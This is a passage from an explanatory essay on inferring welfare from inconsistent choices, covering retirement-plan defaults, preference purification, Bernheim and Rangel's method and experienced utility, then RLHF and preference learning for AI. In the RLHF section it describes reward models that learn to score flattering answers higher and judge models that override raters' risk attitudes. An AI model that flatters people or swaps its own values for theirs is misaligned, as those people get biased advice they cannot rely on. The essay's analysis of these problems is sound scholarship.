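| Real costs, present bias or inattention | Any of the sets they considered | 6% |
| Anchoring | All | No default is unambiguously better than another |
| Anchoring | Only those free of the anchor | 6%, but zero is nearly as good |

For present bias and inattention, counting the as-if costs in full makes little difference to comparisons between ordinary default rates, because few people with high costs opt out. This fits a rule of thumb Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2003, to choose the default that the fewest people will leave. *Optimal Default Options*, a later paper by Bernheim and a co-author, finds that weighted versions of this rule are approximately best when the person setting the default and the people choosing agree on what the activity is worth.

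The best default depends on why defaults affect employees' choices. If present bias is responsible and employees foresee it, a default contribution rate of zero instead of 6% costs them between 0.3% and 2.3% of their earnings, depending on the company and which choices count. If anchoring is responsible and we count only choices free of the anchor, the loss is between 0.15% and 0.39%. Higher defaults also cost employers more in matching contributions and the government more in tax relief, so Bernheim and colleagues conclude that, under anchoring, zero is the best default for society as a whole.

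The advantage of a 6% default also comes largely from the employer's match. When the researchers removed the match and judged present-biased employees by the choices they would make in advance, the best defaults at the three companies became 13%, 0% and 4%.

### People who choose the same way under either default

Another approach is to set aside the reasons for inertia and look for people whom the default doesn't affect. Goldin and Reck develop this method in a separate paper, *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*.

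Suppose 90% of employees are in a plan when the company enrolls them by default, but only 50% join when they have to sign up. Presumably, the 50% who sign up would also stay in if enrolled, and the 10% who opt out would not sign up either. The remaining 40% follow the default.

| | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| In the plan under both defaults | 50% |
| Out of the plan under both defaults | 10% |
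| Follow the default | 40% |

The first two groups are consistent choosers. They make up 60% of employees, and 50/60, or 83%, of them prefer to be in the plan. This step needs four assumptions:

- **The employees under each default are similar.** We usually see each person under only one default, so we have to compare different people.
- **The default doesn't change what is good for them.** Being in the plan has to be worth the same to someone however they got there.
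- **Nobody does the opposite of the default.** Suppose 5% of employees would join only if they had to sign up, and would leave if the company enrolled them. The same totals would then mean that 45% always join and 5% always stay out, so 90% of consistent choosers would prefer the plan.
- **A choice that people make under both defaults reflects what they prefer.** This fails if, for example, some people always stay out because they don't understand the employer's match.

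If all choices count, P* ranks the two options for consistent choosers but not for the 40% of employees who follow the default. Without knowing more about those followers, we can say only that between 50% and 90% of all employees prefer to be in the plan. The share is 50% if none of the followers prefer it and 90% if all of them do.

Applying the 83% to everyone assumes that followers would prefer the plan as often as consistent choosers do, which may not hold. Someone who badly needs the cash, or badly wants the match, has a good reason to act whatever the default is, so followers may be people who care less either way. Followers may also have higher as-if costs, and those costs may be related to how much they want to save.

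In Madrian and Shea's study of automatic enrollment, 401(k) participation rose from 13% to 80% among the lowest-paid employees and from 68% to 95% among the highest-paid.

| | Lowest-paid | Highest-paid |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan under both defaults | 13% | 68% |
| Out of the plan under both defaults | 20% | 5% |
| Follow the default | 67% | 27% |
| Consistent choosers who prefer the plan | 39% | 93% |

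If the two groups were the same size, 76% of all consistent choosers would prefer the plan. But most followers are in the lowest-paid group, where consistent choosers are much less likely to prefer it. If followers share the preferences of consistent choosers at their own pay level, only 66% of all employees prefer the plan.

The 39% is probably too low, because most of these employees had been able to sign up for only three months. An analyst can make the same adjustment for age or other recorded characteristics, but not for unrecorded differences, such as how much debt people have.

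The method also compares only two options, being in the plan and being out of it. An employee who stays in at 3% might prefer 6% to either option.

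## Do people have true preferences beneath their biases?

Suppose an employee saves for retirement if her company enrolls her, but doesn't if she has to sign up. An economist might ask what she would choose if the default had no effect on her. That question may have no answer. She may have good reasons both to save and to spend, and nothing in her mind that determines how to weigh them.

Many behavioral economists assume that people have true preferences beneath their biases. They treat inconsistent choices as the result of mistakes, and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it relies on a picture of the mind that psychology doesn't support. In this picture, each person contains a perfectly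 rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a shell of ordinary human psychology that can give the agent bad information, make errors in calculation or fail to carry out decisions. The economist's job is to work out what the inner agent prefers.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If energy suppliers sell the same electricity under different tariffs, a household that picks a more expensive one has made a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. There is no similar test for what a coffee mug is worth. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for ownership to double the value of a mug, but we can't tell from that which figure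 is wrong.

### The cake at the front

Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a cafeteria the standard example. Customers take more of whatever is at the front of the counter, so the manager can't avoid influencing what they eat. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to arrange the food so that customers are better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

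Infante and colleagues apply this test to a customer named Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. They imagine a second customer, SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. They ask whether he would still take whichever dish is at the front.

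If he concluded that the fruit was better, he would take it wherever it was placed. But his reasons may not settle the matter, because the fruit is healthier, the cake is more enjoyable, and he knows of no correct rate for trading health against enjoyment. In that case, he feels the same pull toward the dish at the front as Joe does, and he goes along with it.

It is hard to say what mistake Joe has made. He believes nothing false and has overlooked nothing. He hasn't given in to a temptation he had decided to resist, because he hadn't decided anything. Infante and colleagues conclude that he breaks no principle of sound reasoning, so removing all his limitations might leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

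One reply is that a rational person must be able to rank any two options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. But a ranking made up by an imaginary person is not a preference Joe already has.

Another reply is that the inner agent could be System 2, which in psychological theory is the slow, reflective counterpart to the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues answer that System 2 evolved later and supports System 1 when System 1 runs into difficulty. Nobody has shown that System 2 could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

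The example proves less if Joe's own reasons determine which option he should choose. If he has diabetes and has firmly decided to avoid sugar, taking the cake because it is at the front looks like a mistake by his own standards. The argument shows that purification can fail even with perfect knowledge of how Joe's mind works, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Savage changes his mind

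Perhaps the demand for consistency can itself show which choice to correct. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, tried this on himself with a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais. In Savage's version, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
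| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage did. These preferences violate expected utility theory in much the same way as the common ratio effect. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and the same under Gambles 3 and 4, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, the two choices are identical.

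Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he wouldn't, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt he had corrected an error. But he would have been just as consistent if he had kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. The theory required him to change one of his choices, and he picked which one by considering a third choice he felt surer about, whereas someone else might feel surer about Gamble 4.

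Economists can also make such corrections with a formula. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker imagined a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. They proposed fitting prospect theory to the answers and then removing the parts that conflict with expected utility theory, such as the extra weight on losses.

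Infante and colleagues ask what error this correction removes. Prospect theory explains the usual answers to Allais's puzzle by giving more weight to the step from a 99% chance to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%. People choose as if they had misjudged the probabilities, even though they have just read them and would say, if asked, that a 1% outcome has a 1% chance.

The doctor still has to choose a treatment, and a consistent model may help. Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor regards this as "regularisation", which means forcing untidy data into a usable form. An economist mapping unemployment might likewise assign one home address to every worker, including those who have two homes or none, without concluding that the second home is an error. If the patient wakes up and disagrees with the model, a doctor who has only regularized the answers has no reason to think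 the patient is wrong.

### Preferences that were never precise

Defenders of purification can drop the idea of an inner agent and say instead that the purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have, given what that person cares about. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, even if rationality requires consistent preferences.

Suppose a woman is choosing between two flats to rent. One is small, tasteful and close to work. The other is large, tacky and close to nature. She picks the first after a miserable commute and the second after seeing photographs of woodland in the agent's office. If she keeps changing her mind, an agent who charges a fee for each change could take a lot of her money. That gives her a reason to settle on one ranking, but it doesn't follow that she ought to settle on any particular one. Her desires may not determine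 how much extra commuting a nearby wood is worth.

She isn't necessarily indifferent between the flats either. If she were, making the second flat one square foot larger should lead her to prefer it, but she may well remain just as torn.

An economist who assigns her a precise preference has to fill in the missing detail, and Thoma suspects that it often comes from the economist's own values. Advocates of nudges tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier food, and Thoma argues that the formula for the unconscious patient pushes people toward risk neutrality. There may be good arguments for health or for risk neutrality, but an economist who relies on them is no longer just helping people get what they want. And if neither flat is better for the woman, steering her toward one interferes with her choice for no benefit.

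### Opportunity instead of preference

Robert Sugden, one of the three critics of the inner agent, would rather not measure preference satisfaction at all. In 2004 he proposed the opportunity criterion, under which people should have the opportunity to get what they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent. The cafeteria meets this criterion if it offers Joe both cake and fruit, so nobody has to decide which is better for him.

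Economists usually address their advice to a planner who wants to do people good, but Sugden addresses his to citizens who are deciding which rules to live under. He argues that markets serve these citizens well by letting them make any exchange that both sides accept. Joe may know that the position of the cake affects him and still not want a manager to choose his lunch.

This approach has trouble with people who want fewer opportunities, such as the payday borrowers who wanted help staying out of debt. Sugden's ideal is a responsible person who treats all their past, present and future actions as their own, including the ones they would rather not take. Vera's plan on Friday to wait for Sunday's reward therefore has no authority over what she does on Saturday. That seems reasonable for a weekend treat but harsh for someone trying to give up heroin.

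People also may not know what is influencing them. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) contrast a baker who displays her nicest desserts with a supermarket that uses scents to alter shoppers' moods. Neither changes the options, and the opportunity criterion offers no clear way to tell skillful selling from manipulation.

Opportunities can also be hard to compare. A menu of cake and fruit offers more than a menu of cake alone. But if the alternative is a menu of soup and bread, neither menu contains the other, and it is hard to say which is the better opportunity without asking how much people like the food. For the same reason, a government can't use the criterion to decide how large a tax on soda should be.

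### Bernheim's defense

Bernheim shares much of this skepticism about true preferences. In his 2016 paper, he suggests that people care about many aspects of their lives and combine them into an overall judgment only when they need one. They may combine them differently on another occasion without being wrong either time. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. On this view, Joe's two choices are separate judgments, and neither is a distorted version of an underlying true preference.

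Bernheim thinks welfare economics can do without true preferences, because the analyst needs to exclude only choices based on misunderstood facts. The household with the expensive tariff thought it was getting a better deal, so its choice doesn't count. Joe can tell cake from fruit, so both his choices count and P* doesn't rank the two dishes.

Infante and colleagues regard the method as similar to purification because Bernheim and Rangel also discard choices that people made when their reasoning was impaired. This is a fair criticism of one of Bernheim and Rangel's original grounds for discarding a choice, that something had kept the person from carrying out a desired course of action. To apply that rule, the analyst has to know which course the person really desired, and so has to assume an inner agent again. The narrower rule about misunderstood facts doesn't have this problem. We can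 find out that a household misread its tariff without knowing how it ranks everything it might buy with the savings.

Thoma agrees that the method avoids the precision fallacy, since it can leave a person's welfare indeterminate. But this means it can't help the cafeteria manager, who has to put something at the front. Bernheim thinks admitting this is more honest than inventing an answer.

### The values that remain

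The method still depends on value judgments. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev identify three principles that economists use to get from choices to welfare:

- **Normative individualism.** Cake can be better for Joe than fruit only if he would choose it over fruit in at least one context. It must be better if he would choose it in every context.
- **Normative context-independence.** Which dish is better for Joe doesn't change with the context.
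- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each context, the dish that Joe chooses is the better one for him.

If Joe's choices never varied, anyone who accepted the first principle would have to accept the other two. But he chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, so consumer sovereignty implies that whichever is at the front is better for him, which contradicts context-independence.

| Approach | How it resolves the conflict | Is cake or fruit better for Joe? |
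|---|---|---|
| Purification | Gives up consumer sovereignty | Whichever he would choose without his biases |
| Opportunity | Gives up context-independence | Whichever he chooses at the time |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Apply both principles only where his choices agree | Unranked |

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that Bernheim has no general theory of which choices are errors. For instance, alcohol damages people's health, but it is unclear whether that makes drinking a mistake. If an analyst said that anyone who drinks must have misunderstood the risk, excluding drinkers' choices on that ground would be as paternalistic as any nudge.

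They suggest a principle of consumer autonomy, under which we can't automatically defer to a choice if the person doesn't know what influenced it. The cafeteria manager could tell Joe that people tend to take whatever is at the front. If he doesn't mind and still takes the cake, we have more reason to respect his choice. If he is annoyed and goes back for the fruit, we have less reason to respect the choices he made before he knew. Knowing about an influence isn't always enough, because someone with an addiction may understand it fully and still wish to be free of it. The analyst also has to decide which of the many influences on Joe to tell him about.

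Kolmar denies that anyone can infer welfare from behavior neutrally and lists several things that choices don't reveal, including how to divide the world into options, what rule people choose by, and how it feels to have their preferences satisfied. People may also have no experience of what a new option would be like. Kolmar argues that economists fill these gaps with assumptions about what is good for people regardless of their attitudes, so a theory presented as deferring to individuals is objectivist in practice.

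This is convincing as an argument against neutrality. When Bernheim and Rangel treat the cake's position as a frame, they assume that it doesn't affect Joe's welfare, which they can't infer from his choices. But some assumptions of this kind take his attitudes into account. We can ask Joe whether he cares where his cake stood on the counter, and he will probably say no. We could also ask whether he would want us to hold him to a choice he made because of a misprinted label. An economist who says that Joe ought to care more about his arteries than about dessert imposes much more on him. Joe's answers are also behavior that somebody has to interpret, so asking him reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

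### What a planner would have to know

Even if everyone had true preferences, a planner might not know enough about them to improve on people's choices. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, assume that each person has a stable utility function but sometimes fails to maximize it. They use a result Manski proved in 1997 to show how little a planner may be able to conclude.

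Suppose treatment A would cure 60% of patients and treatment B would cure 50%. The planner knows both figures, and can require A, require B or let patients choose. Requiring A cures 60%. What free choice achieves depends on how well patients choose, and on how many of them either treatment would cure:

| Patients whom the treatments would cure | Cured if everyone chooses well | Cured if everyone chooses badly |
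|---|---|---|
| 10% by either, 50% by A only, 40% by B only | 100% | 10% |
| 50% by either, 10% by A only, 40% by neither | 60% | 50% |

Both rows fit what the planner knows. Free choice could therefore cure from 10% to 100% of patients, and the planner can't tell whether requiring A would help. The range is narrower when both treatments nearly always work. If A cured 95% and B 90%, free choice would cure between 85% and 100%.

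Manski and Sheshinski also show that the planner has to know both how often people make a mistake and how much they lose by it. Suppose 10% of workers retire far too early and lose $50,000 each, while 50% retire slightly too early and lose $1,000 each. The rarer mistake does ten times as much harm in total. A minimum retirement age might prevent it, but would also hurt workers with a good reason to stop early, such as poor health.

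Some critics conclude that behavioral economists often claim to know more about the best policy than they can, and should treat planners as boundedly rational too. This is a stronger argument against mandates than against giving people information, because printing the full price on a tag, for example, doesn't require knowing anyone's utility function.

### Asking people how they feel

Economists can also ask people about their lives instead of inferring welfare from choices. Kahneman used the term experienced utility for the pleasure or pain that people feel, as opposed to the decision utility inferred from their choices. He proposed recording how people feel from moment to moment and adding up the results. We could then compare Joe's cake days with his fruit days, and perhaps find that he enjoys the cake less than he expects to, which we could not learn from his choices alone.

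But someone has to decide how to add up the moments. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and co-authors had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus some more. Yet when people had to repeat one of the two, most picked the longer one, which had left them with a better memory.

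A choice that lowers the sum of a person's momentary experiences is a mistake if welfare is that sum, but it may be a good choice if welfare depends on how people remember their lives. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that the theorist, not the person, chooses the rule for adding up moments, and that Kahneman later gave more weight to people's memories of their lives.

Asking people how satisfied they are overall avoids that rule, but their answers depend on context too. Infante and colleagues note that people give more weight to whatever part of their lives they are thinking about. People's standards can also change. In *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, Berggren (2026) describes how education can raise people's expectations, so that they report less satisfaction even though their lives are better by a broader standard. To count this as an improvement, we have to accept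 the broader standard.

Daniel Benjamin and co-authors tried to let people set the standard themselves. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), they asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between hypothetical combinations of aspects of well-being, and used their choices to estimate how much weight each aspect should get. Happiness and life satisfaction received a lot of weight, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and values. This fits the finding of Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) that happiness and satisfaction alone don't capture everything that matters to people when they choose.

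With these weights, a government could use surveys to track well-being without assuming that only happiness counts. But the weights come from hypothetical choices, so they may shift with the wording of the question. The researchers also have to decide which aspects to include and how to combine the answers of people who disagree.

### The flood that Norman never hears about

Reports of feelings also leave out anything people care about but don't experience. For example, Norman would have chosen to give the $100 he was taxed for flood relief, but he believes the government wasted it.

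*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) distinguishes theories on which welfare consists in mental states, such as happiness, from theories on which it consists in getting what one prefers. (A third kind lists goods, such as health and friendship, that benefit people whatever they feel or want.) The first two disagree whenever Norman is wrong about what happened to his money:

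| What happens to the $100 | What Norman believes | Judged by his feelings | Judged by his preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps flood victims | It helped them | Better off | Better off |
| It helps flood victims | The government wasted it | Worse off | Better off |
| An official steals it | It helped flood victims | Better off | Worse off |
| An official steals it | An official stole it | Worse off | Worse off |

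We can't find out which column to use by surveying Norman's mood. Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that provides any experience we like supports using the last column. He argued that we wouldn't want to spend our lives connected to it, partly because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them (discussed in Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, 2023).

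On the other hand, it is odd to say that Norman's own life goes better because of a rescue he never hears about. Hausman argues that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and that satisfying them is not what makes people well off. They are good evidence only when people are well informed and choosing with their own interests in mind, and Norman would have given the money for the victims' sake. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, argues that the word "preference" has two senses, one closely connected with choice and the other with welfare. Norman prefers the donation in the first sense, since he would have chosen it, but that may not be enough to make him better off.

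The answer affects what the government owes Norman. If only his feelings count, a convincing lie about flood relief is as good for him as the relief itself.

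## Can an AI system treat a model that predicts choices as a model of values?

AI developers are in much the same position as the analyst who has only Norman's lunch orders. They want a system to do what people value, but they mostly have records of what people chose. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% did not define values and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them.

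### From choices to scores

Many chatbots learn from people's choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three parts. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers then train a reward model, which scores answers, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, while limiting how much its answers change from those of the original model.

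People don't always pick the answer they think is better, so the reward model needs a theory of error. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people are more likely to pick the better answer when the difference is larger. If r is the score:

**chance of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))**

This β measures how reliably people pick the answer with the higher score, and is unrelated to the β used for present bias. If it is zero, people choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always pick the higher-scoring answer. When 73% of people pick A over B, a developer who assumes a β of 1 will infer that A's score is 1 point higher than B's. Assuming a β of 2 would make the gap half a point.

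The formula works well when errors are random. But if three out of four raters choose a worse answer because it flatters them, the model (with a β of 1) scores that answer 1.1 points above the better one. Hiring more raters makes this figure more precise but doesn't correct it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object to the formula in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) because many human errors are systematic.

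### Serve the default or remove it?

A developer can improve the model's predictions by adding a known bias, but problems arise when the system has to act on the model.

In the earlier pension example, 90% of employees were in the plan if the company enrolled them, and 50% if they had to sign up. With a β of 1 and a score of zero for being out of the plan, being in it must score 2.2 under automatic enrollment and zero otherwise. There are many ways to write this down:

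| How the model describes the default | Score if enrolled automatically | Score if they must sign up | Score without the default term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrollment adds 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Having to sign up takes away 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Each default moves the score by 1.1 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

An AI assistant that manages pensions could pick the option that scores highest in a model that predicts employees' choices. If that score includes a term for the default option, the assistant would treat automatic enrollment as better for an employee than signing up for the same plan herself. That is right if the default term reflects paperwork she is glad to avoid, but wrong if it reflects inertia.

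Even if the developer removes the term, the table still gives three answers. The typical employee is indifferent to the plan in the first row and strongly in favor of it in the second. All three versions predict enrollment equally well, so more enrollment data can't help the developer choose among them. The developer needs other evidence, such as how long the forms take to complete.

### Wanting the opposite

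Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer values from behavior just by choosing the simplest theory that fits, as scientists usually do when theories fit the facts equally well.

In this model, a person has a reward function, R, which is what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Together these produce her policy, π, a list of what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The model assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so he would learn nothing new by watching her for longer.

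Any reward function at all is consistent with π, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π regardless. That much is trivial. To bring in simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and acts as she does anyway.
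- All she ever wants is to do exactly what she is doing.
- She wants to do anything else, and always picks the worst option by her own lights.

For any sensible explanation, running its planner on its reward gives her behavior. A few more lines of code turn that behavior into any of the three explanations above, so each of the three is at most a few lines longer than the simplest possible explanation.

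Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. Suppose Norman wants to be healthy but sometimes gives in to sandwiches. Reversing both his aims and his competence adds only two minus signs to the program and gives an explanation that fits the same choices. In this version, he wants to be unhealthy but fails to act on that aim except when a sandwich is in front of him.

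The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which these steps are short. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible explanation the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it would have to specify the size of every bias and explain why anchoring seems to affect how people price chocolate more than how they price wine. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on that conjecture.

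Economists had already found that they could swap the labels "bias" and "preference" in particular models. This result is more general, but it is easy to overinterpret. Nobody seriously thinks that Norman is trying to ruin his health. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the mirror image. To choose between the rows of the pension table, the developer needs a more specific assumption about defaults. With enough such assumptions, the developer can infer the rest from data, but a wrong assumption can make a system confident in a wrong answer.

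Looking at a person's thoughts as well as her choices might reduce how much we have to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call. She may want to win the money and be judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and believe his hand is better than hers because he seems confident. These aims are opposites in this game, and an observer could use her thoughts to tell which one she had. But the observer would first have to know which thoughts were about the cards and which were about her opponent.

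### Building in the biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) is an earlier example of inference with such assumptions. It describes a program that considers many possible combinations of tastes, false beliefs and impatience, and calculates how probable each is given what a person does.

In one test, a simulated person looks for lunch in a small town. He goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. On the cafe trip, he takes a longer route that avoids passing a donut shop. A model that assumes his preferences are consistent over time infers that he prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as noise. The program instead gave a 59% probability that he prefers the cafe, since someone who fears temptation has a reason to take the longer route. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed that he prefers the cafe.

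The program could reach this conclusion because Evans and colleagues defined his preference as what he would want without the extra pull of immediate rewards. This is the long-run criterion, by which Vera's plan on Friday, rather than her choice on Saturday, reflects her preference. The program started from the assumption that donuts were the mistake, so it didn't discover this. The human judges, whose answers were the standard of success, may have shared that assumption, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard.

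It is also hard to know which biases to include. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of known biases will miss any that psychologists haven't found yet. A system could try to learn the biases along with the preferences, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't separate the two without some restriction on what errors people make.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that most algorithms trained on human behavior have this difficulty, though their builders treat the task as pure prediction. In the paper's example, a smart pantry restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner had kept only small bags of Doritos because he finishes any bag in front of him. The pantry detects how quickly they run out and orders larger ones. He grows less happy with the pantry as its predictions of what he eats improve.

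Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an audit of Facebook. Its feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked, users valued posts from both groups about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is because people choose friends deliberately but scroll through a feed almost automatically. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

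They propose collecting some better evidence and using it to interpret the rest. A company could give more weight to slow actions, such as reading an article to the end, than to clicks. It could also ask a small sample of users what they are glad to have seen, learn how their answers relate to their clicks, and use that relationship to interpret everyone else's clicks. If 50-year-olds regret their Doritos and teenage athletes don't, that rule can guide what goes in the pantry without a survey of every customer.

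This is a practical way to choose a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices that count as evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues say that by "preferences" they mean what people would choose more deliberately, and that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. That seems a good standard for the feed, as few people would defend a racial bias they didn't know they had. It is less obviously good for snacks, because Joe might think about cake and fruit at length and still not settle on one.

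### Ten, fifty or a hundred for "Hello"

So far the question has been which preferences lie behind people's choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether every choice has a preference behind it. The paper's main idea comes from survey research, where people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. An earlier version was titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*.

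They looked at a dataset in which some people had rated the same chatbot answer more than once. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a friendly greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points:

| Type of response | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|
| No real opinion | 57% |
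| An opinion formed on the spot | 32% |
| A problem with the task, such as careless reading | 9% |
| A genuine but unsettled preference | 2% |

These are shares of the inconsistent cases only, and the researchers classified the cases themselves. The categories are still useful because a developer should respond to each differently. The developer might discard a rating with no opinion behind it, but should treat an opinion formed on the spot as weak evidence and should fix a confusing task.

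In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, 17% of the pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. The less consistent half of the raters also rated the requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

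That figure shows how much the verdicts depend on whose ratings count, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent. Inconsistent raters may also be more tolerant people whose views deserve consideration, just as employees who follow the default may want different things from those who don't. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves the reward models, and that consistency tests can't catch a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else.

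### Who decides that a label is biased?

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to reduce the influence of biased labels automatically. They give each label its own β:

**β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))**

D is the estimated probability that the label reflects a bias, θ is the point at which doubt starts to count heavily, and k sets how sharply its effect increases around that point. With a θ of 0.5 and a k of 10, a label with a D of 0.9 gets a β of about 0.02, while one with a D of 0.1 gets 0.98. Three suspect labels then have much less influence than one trusted label that disagrees with them.

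The method depends on D, which comes from another language model that is given the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and scores whether the choice looks biased. For the larger of two datasets, the researchers also checked this model on 20 examples of each type of bias, and reversed its scores where they tended to be backwards.

The method works well on the paper's own test, which used multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases, each with one answer counted as right, and simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a chatbot trained in the usual way gave the right answer 1.8% of the time. One trained on the adjusted labels did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a model with no such training. The gains were over 80 points for types of bias that the judge detected reliably, and at most 1 point for types where its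 judgments were close to guessing.

Horter and colleagues score the chosen answer as well as the situation, so a choice keeps full weight if the person resisted a trick question. This is sensible when there is a right answer, but it is quite different from the rule that Bernheim and Rangel favor. They would exclude a choice because the room was too dark to read in, whichever option the person picked. In Horter and colleagues' method, the judge excludes a choice because of what the person picked, so it has to assess which answer is better.

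That is harmless for the gambler's fallacy, since a fair coin has no memory. But Horter and colleagues also list loss aversion and impatience as distortions of feedback, and economists still disagree about how far these are errors. If a rater prefers cautious financial advice, a judge that treats loss aversion as a bias would discount her view, and the reward model would learn the judge's attitude to risk instead of hers. The researchers acknowledge the danger of paternalism and answer that they reinterpret feedback only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational, but the experiments on lotteries show that such evidence can be disputed.

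### Show it or tell it

Perhaps people should just tell an AI system what they want, rather than have it infer this from their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Each then made 13 new choices, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

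| What the AI had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided the choices weren't too easy. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, 56% of people handed their decisions to the better one, which is not clearly different from the 50% expected by chance.

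Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty in putting preferences into words. That is plausible, since many of the instructions were short and vague. But they judge success by what people went on to choose, biases included, which favors any method that copies those biases. The AI-written instructions have this advantage because they also come from choices.

Choices had the largest advantage among people who often violated expected utility theory in the way Savage did before he changed his mind. If Savage had written "be consistent, even when a certain prize tempts me", an agent that obeyed him would have predicted his unreflective choices badly but might have served him well. Ellis and Huang recognize that a person's true preferences may be unclear in cases such as present bias.

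Developers have to take a position on this question. When Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had both kinds of evidence and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49%.

### What economics can lend

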